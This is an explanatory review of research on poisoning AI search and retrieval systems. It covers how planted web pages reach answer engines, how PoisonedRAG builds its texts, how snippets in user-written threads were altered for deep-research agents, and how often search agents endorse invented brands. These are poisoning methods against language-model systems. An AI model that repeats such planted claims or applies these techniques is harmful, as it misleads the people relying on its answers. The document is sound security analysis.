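# How fast, how costly and how lasting are attempts to plant false claims in live AI search answers?

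## How does a newly published page end up in an AI answer?

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the live web and writes one answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity, Claude's web search and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results). An answer engine compares pages for the reader, who would otherwise have to do so from a conventional search engine's list of links. A false statement on a single web page can therefore reach readers inside a fluent answer, with a citation that makes it look checked. Some people publish such statements to sell a product or spread propaganda. How practical this is depends on how soon the claim appears in answers, what it costs to get it there, and how long it stays after someone deletes the page or exposes the campaign.

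*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested ten answer engines from the outside, describes the core of the process in four steps. The engine rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search backend retrieves candidate pages, another program rescores them, and a language model writes an answer from those that remain. Before these steps, a search engine has to find the page and store a copy. Laboratory studies of poisoning usually skip these two early steps by giving the attacker corpus write access, the power to insert documents directly into the collection being searched.

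### From publication to answer

Suppose someone starts a blog and posts a review of a fictional kettle, the Orrin K2, which supposedly boils a liter of water in 41 seconds. The invented name and boiling time serve as markers that let an observer trace an AI answer back to the page.

A search engine must first discover the page, which it does mainly by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists of addresses that site owners supply. Google's *AI features and your website* recommends making content easy to find through internal links. A post on a blog that nobody links to may go undiscovered for a long time, whereas a post on a busy publishing platform often has links from the platform's own pages within minutes.

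Next, a program called a crawler fetches the page for the search engine. The site can forbid this in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, and a hosting company can block the crawler without the author noticing. OpenAI warns in its overview of its crawlers that a site that blocks its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a plain navigational link. OpenAI's systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt.

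A fetched page still has to enter the index, the stored and searchable copy of the web. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners that sets out the conditions for appearing in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google must have indexed the page, the page must be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet of text, and the site's settings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for owners, must include it in the generative features. Separate systems filter out spam. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that a page will appear. Search Engine Land points out that Google may index a page and never link to it in an AI answer.

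When a user asks about fast kettles, the engine may not search at all. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 and found that 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's had no logged page visit, although every model had search switched on. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, report far higher rates, with ChatGPT searching on 98.6% of prompts and Perplexity on all 602. The two results are compatible because Strauss and colleagues used real users' conversations with older models, while Zhang and colleagues used prompts that researchers had written to study searching.

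Google does not write an AI Overview for every query. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, but for only 4.8% of queries on topics that had begun trending within the previous five days. A planted claim about breaking news may therefore have no AI Overview to appear in.

If the engine does search, it seldom uses the user's exact words. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. A question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might produce "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the user asks about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, for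 "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user's location and saved memories can also change the wording. The kettle review might therefore match the user's question but none of the queries the engine sends.

At the retrieval step, the review competes with every other page that fits the query. It has almost no competition when a user asks for the Orrin K2 by name, but it competes with thousands of established reviews when a user asks for the best fast kettle. Reranking then reorders the candidates by relevance and credibility, according to Liu and colleagues. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results on "multiple factors" and that it does not guarantee placement.

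A model may read a page and still not cite it. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant sites per answer and cited a median of five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers.

An answer can cite a page without passing its claim on to the reader. Zhang and colleagues call the final step, in which the answer takes up the page's content, absorption. They estimate it with a score that rises when an answer refers to a page early and often and shares its wording. ChatGPT cited fewer pages per prompt than Perplexity (6.9 against 16.4 on average), but the pages it cited scored higher (0.27 against 0.06). A page and an answer can also share wording because both repeat common knowledge. Markers, which Liu and colleagues used when they planted an invented concept, avoid this problem. From the day Perplexity first cited their pages, it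 cited them in 13 of 35 answers but repeated a marker in none. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, repeated one in 23 of 35.

One page can be enough, though. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that was still hours away. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim that Paul had won.

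### Adding the waits and multiplying the chances

Citation latency is the time from publishing a page until an answer first cites it. It is a sum of waiting times:

citation latency = wait for discovery + wait for crawl + wait for indexing + wait for the first answer that cites the page

The first three terms together make up the indexing latency, the time until an engine can retrieve the page at all. The last term depends on chance, because each new answer may or may not cite the page. For any one answer, the chance that it cites the page and repeats the claim is a product:

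P(cited and repeated) = P(indexed) × P(engine searches | indexed) × P(retrieved | engine searches) × P(kept after reranking | retrieved) × P(cited | kept) × P(claim repeated | cited)

The bar means "given that", and each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a search engine discovers the kettle review after 6 hours, crawls it 10 hours later and takes another 20 hours to index it. The indexing latency is then 36 hours, after which P(indexed) is 1. The engine runs a search for 90% of relevant questions, retrieves the review in 40% of those searches, keeps it in half of those cases and cites it in half of the cases where it keeps it. The chance that an answer cites the review is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, or about one in eleven. If half of the answers that cite the review also repeat the 41-second figure, the claim reaches the reader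 with a citation in 4.5% of answers.

Published citation latencies depend partly on how often researchers ask the question. With the same numbers as above, each answer has a 0.09 chance of citing the page, so the first citation takes about 11 questions on average. A researcher who asks once a day will wait about 11 days after indexing and report a latency of about 12.5 days. One who asks ten times a day will report a little over 2.5 days for the same page.

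The arithmetic treats every answer as independent, but an engine that passes over a page once is likely to do so again when asked the same question. It also covers only answers that cite the page. A model can repeat a claim without naming its source, which is why Liu and colleagues counted citations and markers separately.

### Stored copies and live fetches

An engine can get a page's text from an indexed copy that a crawler made earlier, or it can fetch the page while the user waits. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programs for the two jobs. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot determines what can appear in ChatGPT's search results, while ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits. Anthropic divides the work the same way between Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, but says both obey robots.txt.

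Google's *URL context* describes a tool for developers who build on Gemini, which combines an index with live fetching. When the developer supplies an address, the tool first looks for the page in an internal index cache. If the page is missing, for instance because it is very new, the tool fetches it live. The cached copy may be old, and Google Cloud's *URL context* warns developers that the information may be stale.

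A live fetch removes the wait for indexing only when the engine already has the page's address. If a user pastes the link to the kettle review into a chat, the model may read it seconds after publication. This doesn't show whether the review would reach someone who only asks about kettles, because the engine would first have to get the address from an index.

### Which index stands behind which engine

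Google is the best documented case. Its AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary Search results, so they cannot show a page as a source until Google Search has indexed it.

ChatGPT draws on several sources. When OpenAI introduced the search function, it named outside search providers and content that partners such as news publishers deliver directly. Fortune (2024) reported that an OpenAI vice president, Srinivas Narayanan, had confirmed Bing as one provider, and that the company had not named the others. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Quietly Adds Shopify As A Shopping Search Partner* reported that OpenAI's documentation listed Shopify beside Bing by May 2025. For business and university workspaces, OpenAI still names Bing as the search engine it sends queries to. On its general help page, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other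 search providers". It does not say there how often answers rely on its own crawler and how often on a partner's index, so nobody outside the company can tell which one a new page depends on.

Brave Search supplies Anthropic with search results. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, noticed that Anthropic had added Brave to its list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle its customers' data. When he asked Claude for pelican facts, the ten results it cited exactly matched Brave's results for the same search. A copy of the list that ConductAtlas stored in September 2026 includes Brave Search and TurboPuffer, a search database, under web search. Anthropic does not explain on its crawler page how it combines Brave's results with what Claude-SearchBot collects.

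Outside observers can infer a little more from the citations. Liu and colleagues found that Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to sites belonging to its owner ByteDance, 13.5 times the share those sites received on the other engines. Privileged access to ByteDance's platforms would produce this pattern, but so would a simple preference in ranking. In *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) still describe the way these engines choose their sources as largely opaque.

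All of this concerns claims that an engine retrieves when it answers. A language model can also learn a claim in training, when its developer fits it to a large body of text, before anyone asks the question. OpenAI and Anthropic collect training text with separate crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so a site can admit a company's search crawler while refusing its training crawler. (If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.) A learned claim can appear in answers only once the company releases a model trained on the page, and deleting the page does not remove the claim from that model. Liu and colleagues excluded this route from their study. Markers make the exclusion credible, because if a phrase coined last week appears in an answer from a model whose training ended months ago, the engine must have retrieved it.

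### Three Google products, three sets of sources

Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini all draw on Google's search technology. To test whether a page that reaches one of them also tends to reach the others, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to each in December 2025 and compared the sources for the 7,439 queries on which all three returned sources. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. They also ran a sample of 100 queries twice on each product under the same conditions to see how much of the difference was random.

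| Lists compared | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Google Search, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

Each list had about nine sources, so a similarity of 0.11 means that AI Overviews and Gemini typically shared only about two pages. Randomness cannot explain this, because even Gemini, the least stable of the three, produced lists that overlapped far more with each other than with those of either other system.

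Part of the gap comes from publishers' choices. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, that the other two products cited regularly. All 21 use the Google-Extended control to withhold their content from Gemini's training and answers. On questions those publishers cover, a planted page competes with fewer reputable sources in Gemini than in Google Search.

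Once the kettle review is in Google's index, AI Overviews might cite it the next day, while Gemini might never cite it. A latency measured on one engine therefore cannot be assumed to apply to another, especially when the engines use different indexes. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with the sources of AI Overviews (0.23).

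## What do laboratory poisoning attacks assume that a live attacker lacks?

Most laboratory studies of poisoning let the attacker write directly to the corpus, so they start near the end of the process described above. Researchers thus set several factors in the product above to 1, starting with P(indexed), and count how often the answer repeats the planted falsehood. Success rates in this setting often exceed 90%.

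The systems under attack use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever picks texts from a collection and a language model uses them to answer questions. Answer engines search the web, but many RAG systems search a far smaller collection, such as a company's manuals.

### Five texts among millions

The standard attack is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker chooses a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that will answer, but can insert a few texts for each chosen question.

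A planted text has to meet two conditions. The first, the retrieval condition, is that the retriever selects the text for the question. The retrievers in these experiments turn the question Q and every text T into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning, and score each text by how similar its vector is to the question's:

score(Q, T) = similarity(vector of Q, vector of T)

The language model receives the k texts with the highest scores, and Zou and colleagues normally set k to 5. The second condition, called the generation condition, is that the model gives the wrong answer when it reads only the planted text. A text that meets this condition should also have some influence when the model reads it alongside others.

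The two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question gets an excellent score but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words that presented the wrong answer as fact. If a model that read only this passage did not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 wrote another. It needed about two attempts on average. The researchers then put the question itself, word for word, in front of the passage. An exact copy matches the question so closely that the attacker needs no knowledge of the retriever. In a second version, for an attacker who has the retriever's parameters, an algorithm adjusted the wording of the copied question to raise the score further. The two versions had about the same success rates.

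The researchers tested the attack on three public collections, with 100 factual questions for each and five planted texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the simpler version of the attack produced the wrong answer for 97% of questions on a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, 99% on one of about 5.2 million Wikipedia texts, and 91% on one of about 8.8 million texts from web pages. Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

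Attacks that met only one condition did worse. In the smallest collection, texts containing only the question filled all five retrieved places but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. The false passages without the question filled 48% of the places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

The attack was easier than "five texts among millions" suggests, because the model was given only five texts, and on average 96% of them were planted. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 texts, so that at most a tenth could be planted, success on the larger Wikipedia collection fell from 99% to 41%. That is still a high rate for such a small minority, and later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods.

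### The stages that the design leaves out

In this design a text is searchable as soon as the attacker inserts it, with no discovery, crawling, indexing or spam filtering. The system runs a search every time, using the user's exact words. The retriever ranks texts only by similarity, whereas a web search engine can also consider links and a site's reputation. No reranker rescores the candidates, no moderator deletes anything, and the experiment ends before anyone could notice the false text. The only recorded expense is computing, mainly about two GPT-4 calls per text.

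Some of the paper's tests add conditions that a live attacker would face, and the attack succeeds less often in each. To test a possible defense, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the question before the search, which approximates the query rewriting that answer engines do. The planted texts still opened with the original wording, so in the smallest collection their share of the retrieved texts fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%. On the web-page collection, the success rate fell from 91% to 79%. Attacks on an agent that plans its own searches over several steps succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets of questions.

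Other researchers have added back the processing steps between the document collection and the model. Working systems usually cut long documents into chunks before storing them, which can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the falsehood. *Confundo* (2026) notes that earlier attacks often weren't tested on this step because the test documents were too short to need cutting. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks "degrade severely" after chunking and reranking, which rescores the retrieved candidates. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also reports a significant drop after reranking.

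These drops show how fragile the older attacks are, but they don't show the most an attacker could achieve. All three papers also build attacks for the fuller pipeline, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports much higher success for its own. *Confundo* warns that testing a system with the older attacks may give a company a false sense of security.

### The case for and against corpus write access

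Zou and colleagues reasonably assumed write access to the corpus, because they wanted to know whether a few false texts can control a model's answer once they are in the collection. If they had published the texts on the web and waited, a failure could have come from a slow crawler, a spam filter, a low rank or a model that rejected the claims, and they could not have told which. A fixed collection also lets other researchers repeat the experiment and compare defenses, and it keeps false claims away from real readers.

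In some systems, attackers do have this power. An employee who can edit the company wiki can change what the company's assistant reads. *DenialRAG* (2026) mentions enterprise wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. Wikipedia is a partial case, since anyone can edit it but other editors may undo the change. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which its authors considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. *InceptionRAG* (2026) defends the assumption more broadly, arguing that systems that answer general questions often take in text from unverified or changing sources.

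This last defense is weaker than it appears, because publishing a web page does not ensure that it will be indexed or retrieved. *DenialRAG* lists indexed web pages and company wikis together as openings for an attacker, but someone who can edit the wiki can already add text to the collection the system searches, while someone with a new website must still get it indexed.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) argue that assuming write access is often unrealistic for private or curated collections, because outsiders cannot add to them. Outsiders can add pages to the open web, but they argue that getting a search engine to return those pages is hard enough to sustain a search optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year. They also criticize much research on generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of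 writing and placing content so that answer engines cite or repeat it, because such studies typically start from a fixed set of top search results and so assume that the content will be retrieved.

The assumption is still standard. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes write access to part of the knowledge source as a common threat model, and *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defense published in November, also grants the attacker that access. This makes sense for testing a defense, which ought to hold against a strong opponent, but less sense for forecasting live attacks. If everything else is equal, the laboratory success rate is an upper limit on the live rate, because a live attack must also get through steps that the laboratory assumes always succeed. Estimating the chances of success at those steps takes experiments on working engines, such as Liu and colleagues' publication of marked pages or tests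 of search spam against AI search.

### Adding a sentence to a page that already ranks

An attacker might avoid most of the early stages by writing on someone else's page. A Reddit thread that Google already returns for a question has been discovered, crawled and ranked, and anyone with an account may be able to comment on it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this approach with deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long, cited report.

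They first checked whether such pages come up reliably. They put 176 questions, grouped into 11 topics such as canceling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. All three searched Google through a commercial interface. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where ordinary users post the content. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube product-comparison video for 11 questions.

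For the attack, the researchers chose the user-written page that each agent had retrieved most often on each topic. They altered the search results with a program running between the agent and the search service, and posted nothing online. Only when the chosen page appeared in the results did the program add about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link.

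This let Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov separate exposure, meaning that the agent received the altered text, from what the agent then did with it. They saw no mention of the fictional name without exposure, so the overall rate is a simple product:

P(mentioned) = P(exposed) × P(mentioned | exposed)

| Agent | Exposed | Cited, if exposed | Mentioned, if exposed | Mentioned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
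| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes, so it cited the altered page whenever its search returned it. Only 30.7% of its reports named the fictional entity. In about 39% of runs the search never returned the page, and in half of the rest the report cited the page without repeating the name. OmniThink was the hardest to influence, probably because it keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing.

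Exposure varied greatly by topic. Co-STORM never received an altered page on the two supplement topics, muscle building and weight loss, because few user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the results for those topics. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised STORM's exposure to 87.5% and its overall mention rate to 45.8%.

All these figures assume that an attacker can add text to pages that already rank, and that the addition works at once. On the live web, a moderator may delete an attacker's comment. If it survives, the search engine has to crawl the page again before the comment can appear in its results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov acknowledge that they tested neither moderation nor recrawling. Their simulation also put the comment in the search snippet every time, whereas a real snippet holds about 25 words from a thread that may run to thousands and won't necessarily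 include the new comment.

In a second test, the attack weakened but still worked when the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. They put a planted passage of about 130 words at the very end, the least favorable position for the attack. The passage made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet Co-STORM named the fictional entity in 18.8% of reports, STORM in 30.7% and OmniThink in 18.3%.

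The choice of questions also matters. The 11 topics were mostly rewordings of the same few questions, and the researchers picked the target page after seeing which pages the agents had retrieved for those questions. They later ran a more varied set of 460 questions adapted from posts in online communities about supplements, many of them on substances that US regulators have not approved. Co-STORM was exposed in 21.5% of these runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%. The 10% figure is probably the better guide to what one altered page can do across a broad subject, though it also doesn't account for moderation or the wait for a new crawl.

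The researchers could not alter what commercial agents retrieve, so they only counted citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. An attacker who relies on Reddit threads would have some chance of getting them cited by Gemini but hardly any with OpenAI's agent.

### After the planted page reaches the agent

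Two other studies test what search agents do with false pages they encounter. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gives the attacker a place in the search results without having to earn it. The researchers saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages promoting an invented product or service. A program returned these altered results for each agent's first search, whatever its wording. If a later search differed enough from the prepared queries, the agent received clean live results.

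Chen and colleagues ran 264 attacks on each of 13 models and gave each attack a guaranteed place at the top of the results. Another model judged whether the final answer recommended the invented target. It did in 13.4% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The type of attack also mattered, and the models had evidently learned to ignore planted commands better than planted evidence. Instructions hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3% of cases, and a misleading snippet above a neutral page worked in 1.2%. A single page made to look like an institution's work succeeded in 14.2% of cases. Three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%, and three that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%.

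Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. One page from the seemingly independent set succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Extra copies of a single source added almost nothing. Moving the three pages from the top of the ten results to the middle or bottom had no statistically significant effect. In this setup, success depended mainly on how many different pages were in the results, and the researchers put them there themselves. They caution that their figures do not directly predict attack rates on the live web, where rankings shift and other sites compete for the same places.

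In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) make planted pages compete with real ones for retrieval, but only within a closed copy of part of the web. They collected 72,039 real pages about eight kinds of consumer product, including sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes, and added 770 false ones, five for each of 154 fictional brands. A search engine with a reranker returned ten results per query, showing only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to open a page to read it. A planted page could therefore fail because the search did not return it or because the agent did not open it.

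Bi and colleagues prepared three versions of the false pages. The first stated the claim bluntly, the second worked it into a plausible guide or review, and the third surrounded it with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. Ten models answered 120 questions under each version. Among runs in which a false brand appeared in the agent's search results or in a page it opened, the share of final answers that described the brand favorably ranged across the models from 27% to 60% for the blunt version and from 32% to 69% for the one with apparent support.

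A prompt telling the agents to be wary of unfamiliar brands lowered the rate for all ten models on the third version, though only slightly for some. It also led agents to obtain independent evidence about the false brand in about 17% of exposed runs, up from about 2% under the ordinary prompt.

These rates are far higher than those Chen and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed a false brand in 51.6% of exposed runs on the third version with the ordinary prompt, whereas none of Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model. The two studies tested different models and asked different questions, which were in Chinese and all about consumer products in one study and in English and on mixed topics in the other. They also defined failure differently. Bi and colleagues counted even a remark that the brand was "worth considering", while Chen and colleagues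 required a recommendation. No single laboratory figure for P(claim repeated | retrieved) can therefore be used in a forecast for the live web.

The closed collection also makes false pages easier to retrieve than they would be on the web. About one page in 95 was false, and no false page had to get into the index or outrank the rest of the web's pages on sunscreen. The search step is real, but its results depend on the proportion of false pages in the collection.

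### Counting the losses at every step

Research on a different target shows how much the omitted stages can matter. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined how likely a comment on a random web page is to end up in a language model's training data. They estimated a probability for each stage and multiplied them, a method that would also suit live search well. Their figures do not apply to live search, however, because they concern the training route described earlier.

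They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored copies with test text and ran the pages through the software that turns web pages into training data. The planted text survived extraction from the page's code in 71.9% of cases. Three successive filters, for basic format, language and quality, passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall:

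0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would succeed. The largest loss comes at the first stage, because most pages have no comments. On a page that has them, the chance of success is about 4%. An experiment that began by inserting the comment into the training data would have missed all of these losses.

An attack can be practical even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model. At the estimated rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the training data, which the researchers consider within reach of automated commenting. They also found that text in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because the advertisements load only after the crawler has stored the page.

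The 3.4% estimate may be too high, because real sites may block automated accounts or delete what they post. The researchers posted comments only on test sites that they ran themselves, and they took the presence of comments as a sign that an attacker could post. They also tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

### What each study assumes

None of the five studies published a false claim on the live web, measured a campaign's financial cost, or followed a claim after its removal. Some assume more of the steps between a claim's publication and its appearance in an answer than others do.

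| Study | Publication | Indexing | Ranking | Cost | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Attacker inserts five texts per question into the collection | Immediate and certain | Similarity to the question alone, against millions of other texts | About two GPT-4 calls per text; no price for access | Texts stay in place |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Attacker can add text to popular public pages; simulated | Page already indexed; new text appears at once | Real Google results determine whether the page comes up | No estimate | Text survives moderation |
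| Chen and colleagues | Attacker already has pages online; simulated | Certain | Guaranteed place among the ten results of the first search, usually at the top | No estimate | Pages stay in place |
| Bi and colleagues | Researchers add 770 pages to a closed collection | Immediate and certain | Real competition, but only against 72,039 pages | No estimate | Pages stay in place |
| Graf and colleagues | Attacker can post wherever a page has comments (3.4% of pages) | No search index; 71.9% survive text extraction and 5.5% of those pass the filters | Not applicable to training data | Number of pages to try; no price | Comments stay up until the crawl |

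## How soon after publication do AI answers cite a planted claim?

On the live web, at least one answer engine will often cite an invented claim within a day or two of publication. Another engine may take most of a week to cite the same pages, or never cite them, and dozens of posts can go uncited if they are on a site the engines don't favor. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made the most detailed measurements, in experiments they ran in the spring of 2026. In much smaller tests, a BBC journalist and a search consultant each got an invented claim into AI answers within a day using a single page.

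### How the Fudan team planted its claims

The researchers tested four engines used mainly in English (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok) and six Chinese ones (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). Before publishing anything, they checked which sites each engine tended to cite. In March they put 120 questions to every engine, about half of them in Chinese, and recorded 17,211 citations. Some engines relied heavily on a few sites. Wenxin's top twenty sites supplied 70.8% of its citations, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek's top twenty.

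Many of the most cited sites were open publishing platforms, where ordinary account holders can post. For each engine, the researchers chose the most cited site where they could publish. The same site was chosen for some engines, which left nine platforms: Baijiahao, WeChat's public accounts, CSDN, SMZDM, Zhihu, Sohu, Douyin, YouTube and Medium. Moderation would add little to the wait on most such sites, since 18 of 22 platforms in a separate test published new posts within minutes or with no visible review.

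In April the team published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of the nine platforms. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. The articles on each topic contained their own markers. Those on the Cactus Gravity Protocol cited a nonexistent institute, SOFDI, and claimed the protocol reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%.

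To make sure that any later appearance came from their own articles, the researchers questioned all ten engines before publishing. For the two invented topics, they required that fewer than 5% of the engines give a specific factual claim about the topic, which with ten engines meant none. Many pages already discussed the programmer debate, so for that topic they applied the same test to the markers. They also checked that the markers were absent from ordinary web search results.

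After publication, the researchers asked each of 10 engines five questions a day on each of three topics for seven days. For the invented concept, they first asked what it was, then what its uses were and how it compared with alternatives. They obtained 1,004 of a possible 1,050 answers.

### First citations of the invented concept

Eight of the ten engines cited at least one article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol within the week. Their first citations came from 24 hours to more than five days after publication. Liu and colleagues report the day for only a few engines, but readers can roughly estimate it for the others from the table of results.

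For each engine and topic, the table counts answers only from the day of the first citation onward. Since the team asked five questions a day for seven days, the number of answers counted indicates when the counting began:

first day of citation ≈ 8 − (answers counted ÷ 5)

A count of 35 covers all seven days, so the first citation came on day 1, while a count of 20 covers only days 4 to 7. Grok's count of 32 and Google AI's 33 are more than six days could produce, so they also suggest a first citation on day 1, with a few answers missing.

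| Engine | Answers counted | Inferred day of first citation | Answers citing a planted page | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 35 | 1 | 86% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI | 33 | 1 | 45% | 6% |
| Grok | 32 | 1 | 94% | 53% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 3 | 64% | 48% |
| Kimi | 20 | 4 | 65% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 4 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
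| Qwen | none | no citation in seven days | – | – |
| DeepSeek | none | no citation in seven days | – | – |

The days in the table are inferences, and missing answers could shift some of them. For example, Kimi's count of 20 might mean that it first cited a page on day 3 and that five later answers were lost. But the inferred days match the few that Liu and colleagues report. They say Doubao cited the concept on day 1, while ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, on days 3 to 5.

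If the inferences are right, four engines cited the concept on the first day, and the median for all ten falls between day 3 and day 4. An attacker who needed one particular engine to cite a claim could not count on it doing so within a day.

Chance can delay a first citation, as in the kettle example, but it probably does not fully explain the slower engines' long delays. From day 4, ChatGPT cited a planted page in 35% of its answers. At that rate, if answers were independent, the probability that none of a day's five answers would cite a planted page is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. The probability of three such days in a row is about 0.2%. Answers to questions on the same topic are not independent, so the true probabilities are higher, but these figures suggest that ChatGPT's search could not yet find the pages or was still ranking them too low to use.

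### Why the same week gives both 17.5% and 46.9%

Over the whole week, 176 of the 1,004 answers cited a planted page, a cite rate of 17.5%. Liu and colleagues' table starts counting answers at each engine's first citation, so its counts add up to 176 of 375 answers, or 46.9%.

Waiting time explains little of the difference. By the reconstruction above, about 110 answers came from engines that had not yet cited a topic but later did. Removing only those answers raises the rate from 17.5% to about 20%. The rest of the increase comes from removing the 16 combinations of engine and topic, out of 30, that produced no citation all week.

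Yuanbao's 100% shows how the higher kind of rate can mislead. It rests on five answers from a single day, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 100%. If Yuanbao answered every question that week, it cited the concept in 5 of 35 answers, fewer than ChatGPT's 7 of 35. Starting the count on the day of the first citation also inflates the rate somewhat, because the count then always includes at least one success.

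The 17.5% figure better estimates what an attacker could expect in the first week before knowing which engines will respond. The 46.9% figure is how often an engine cites the pages once it has started citing them. Both figures average over three very different topics. The invented concept was cited much more often than the other two, accounting for 129 of the 176 citing answers. About 37% of all answers on that topic that week cited the pages.

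Markers of a planted claim were rarer than citations, appearing in 75 of the 1,004 answers (7.5%). All but two of those 75 answers came on or after the day the engine first cited a planted page on the topic.

### Ten more invented topics

Three topics are too few to show that the result generalizes, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented ones, including a television show, a soymilk stall, a theme park and a bookstore. They published one post per topic on each of Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, then asked all ten engines three questions a day for a week. Nine of the ten topics succeeded, and all nine were first cited on day 1 or day 2.

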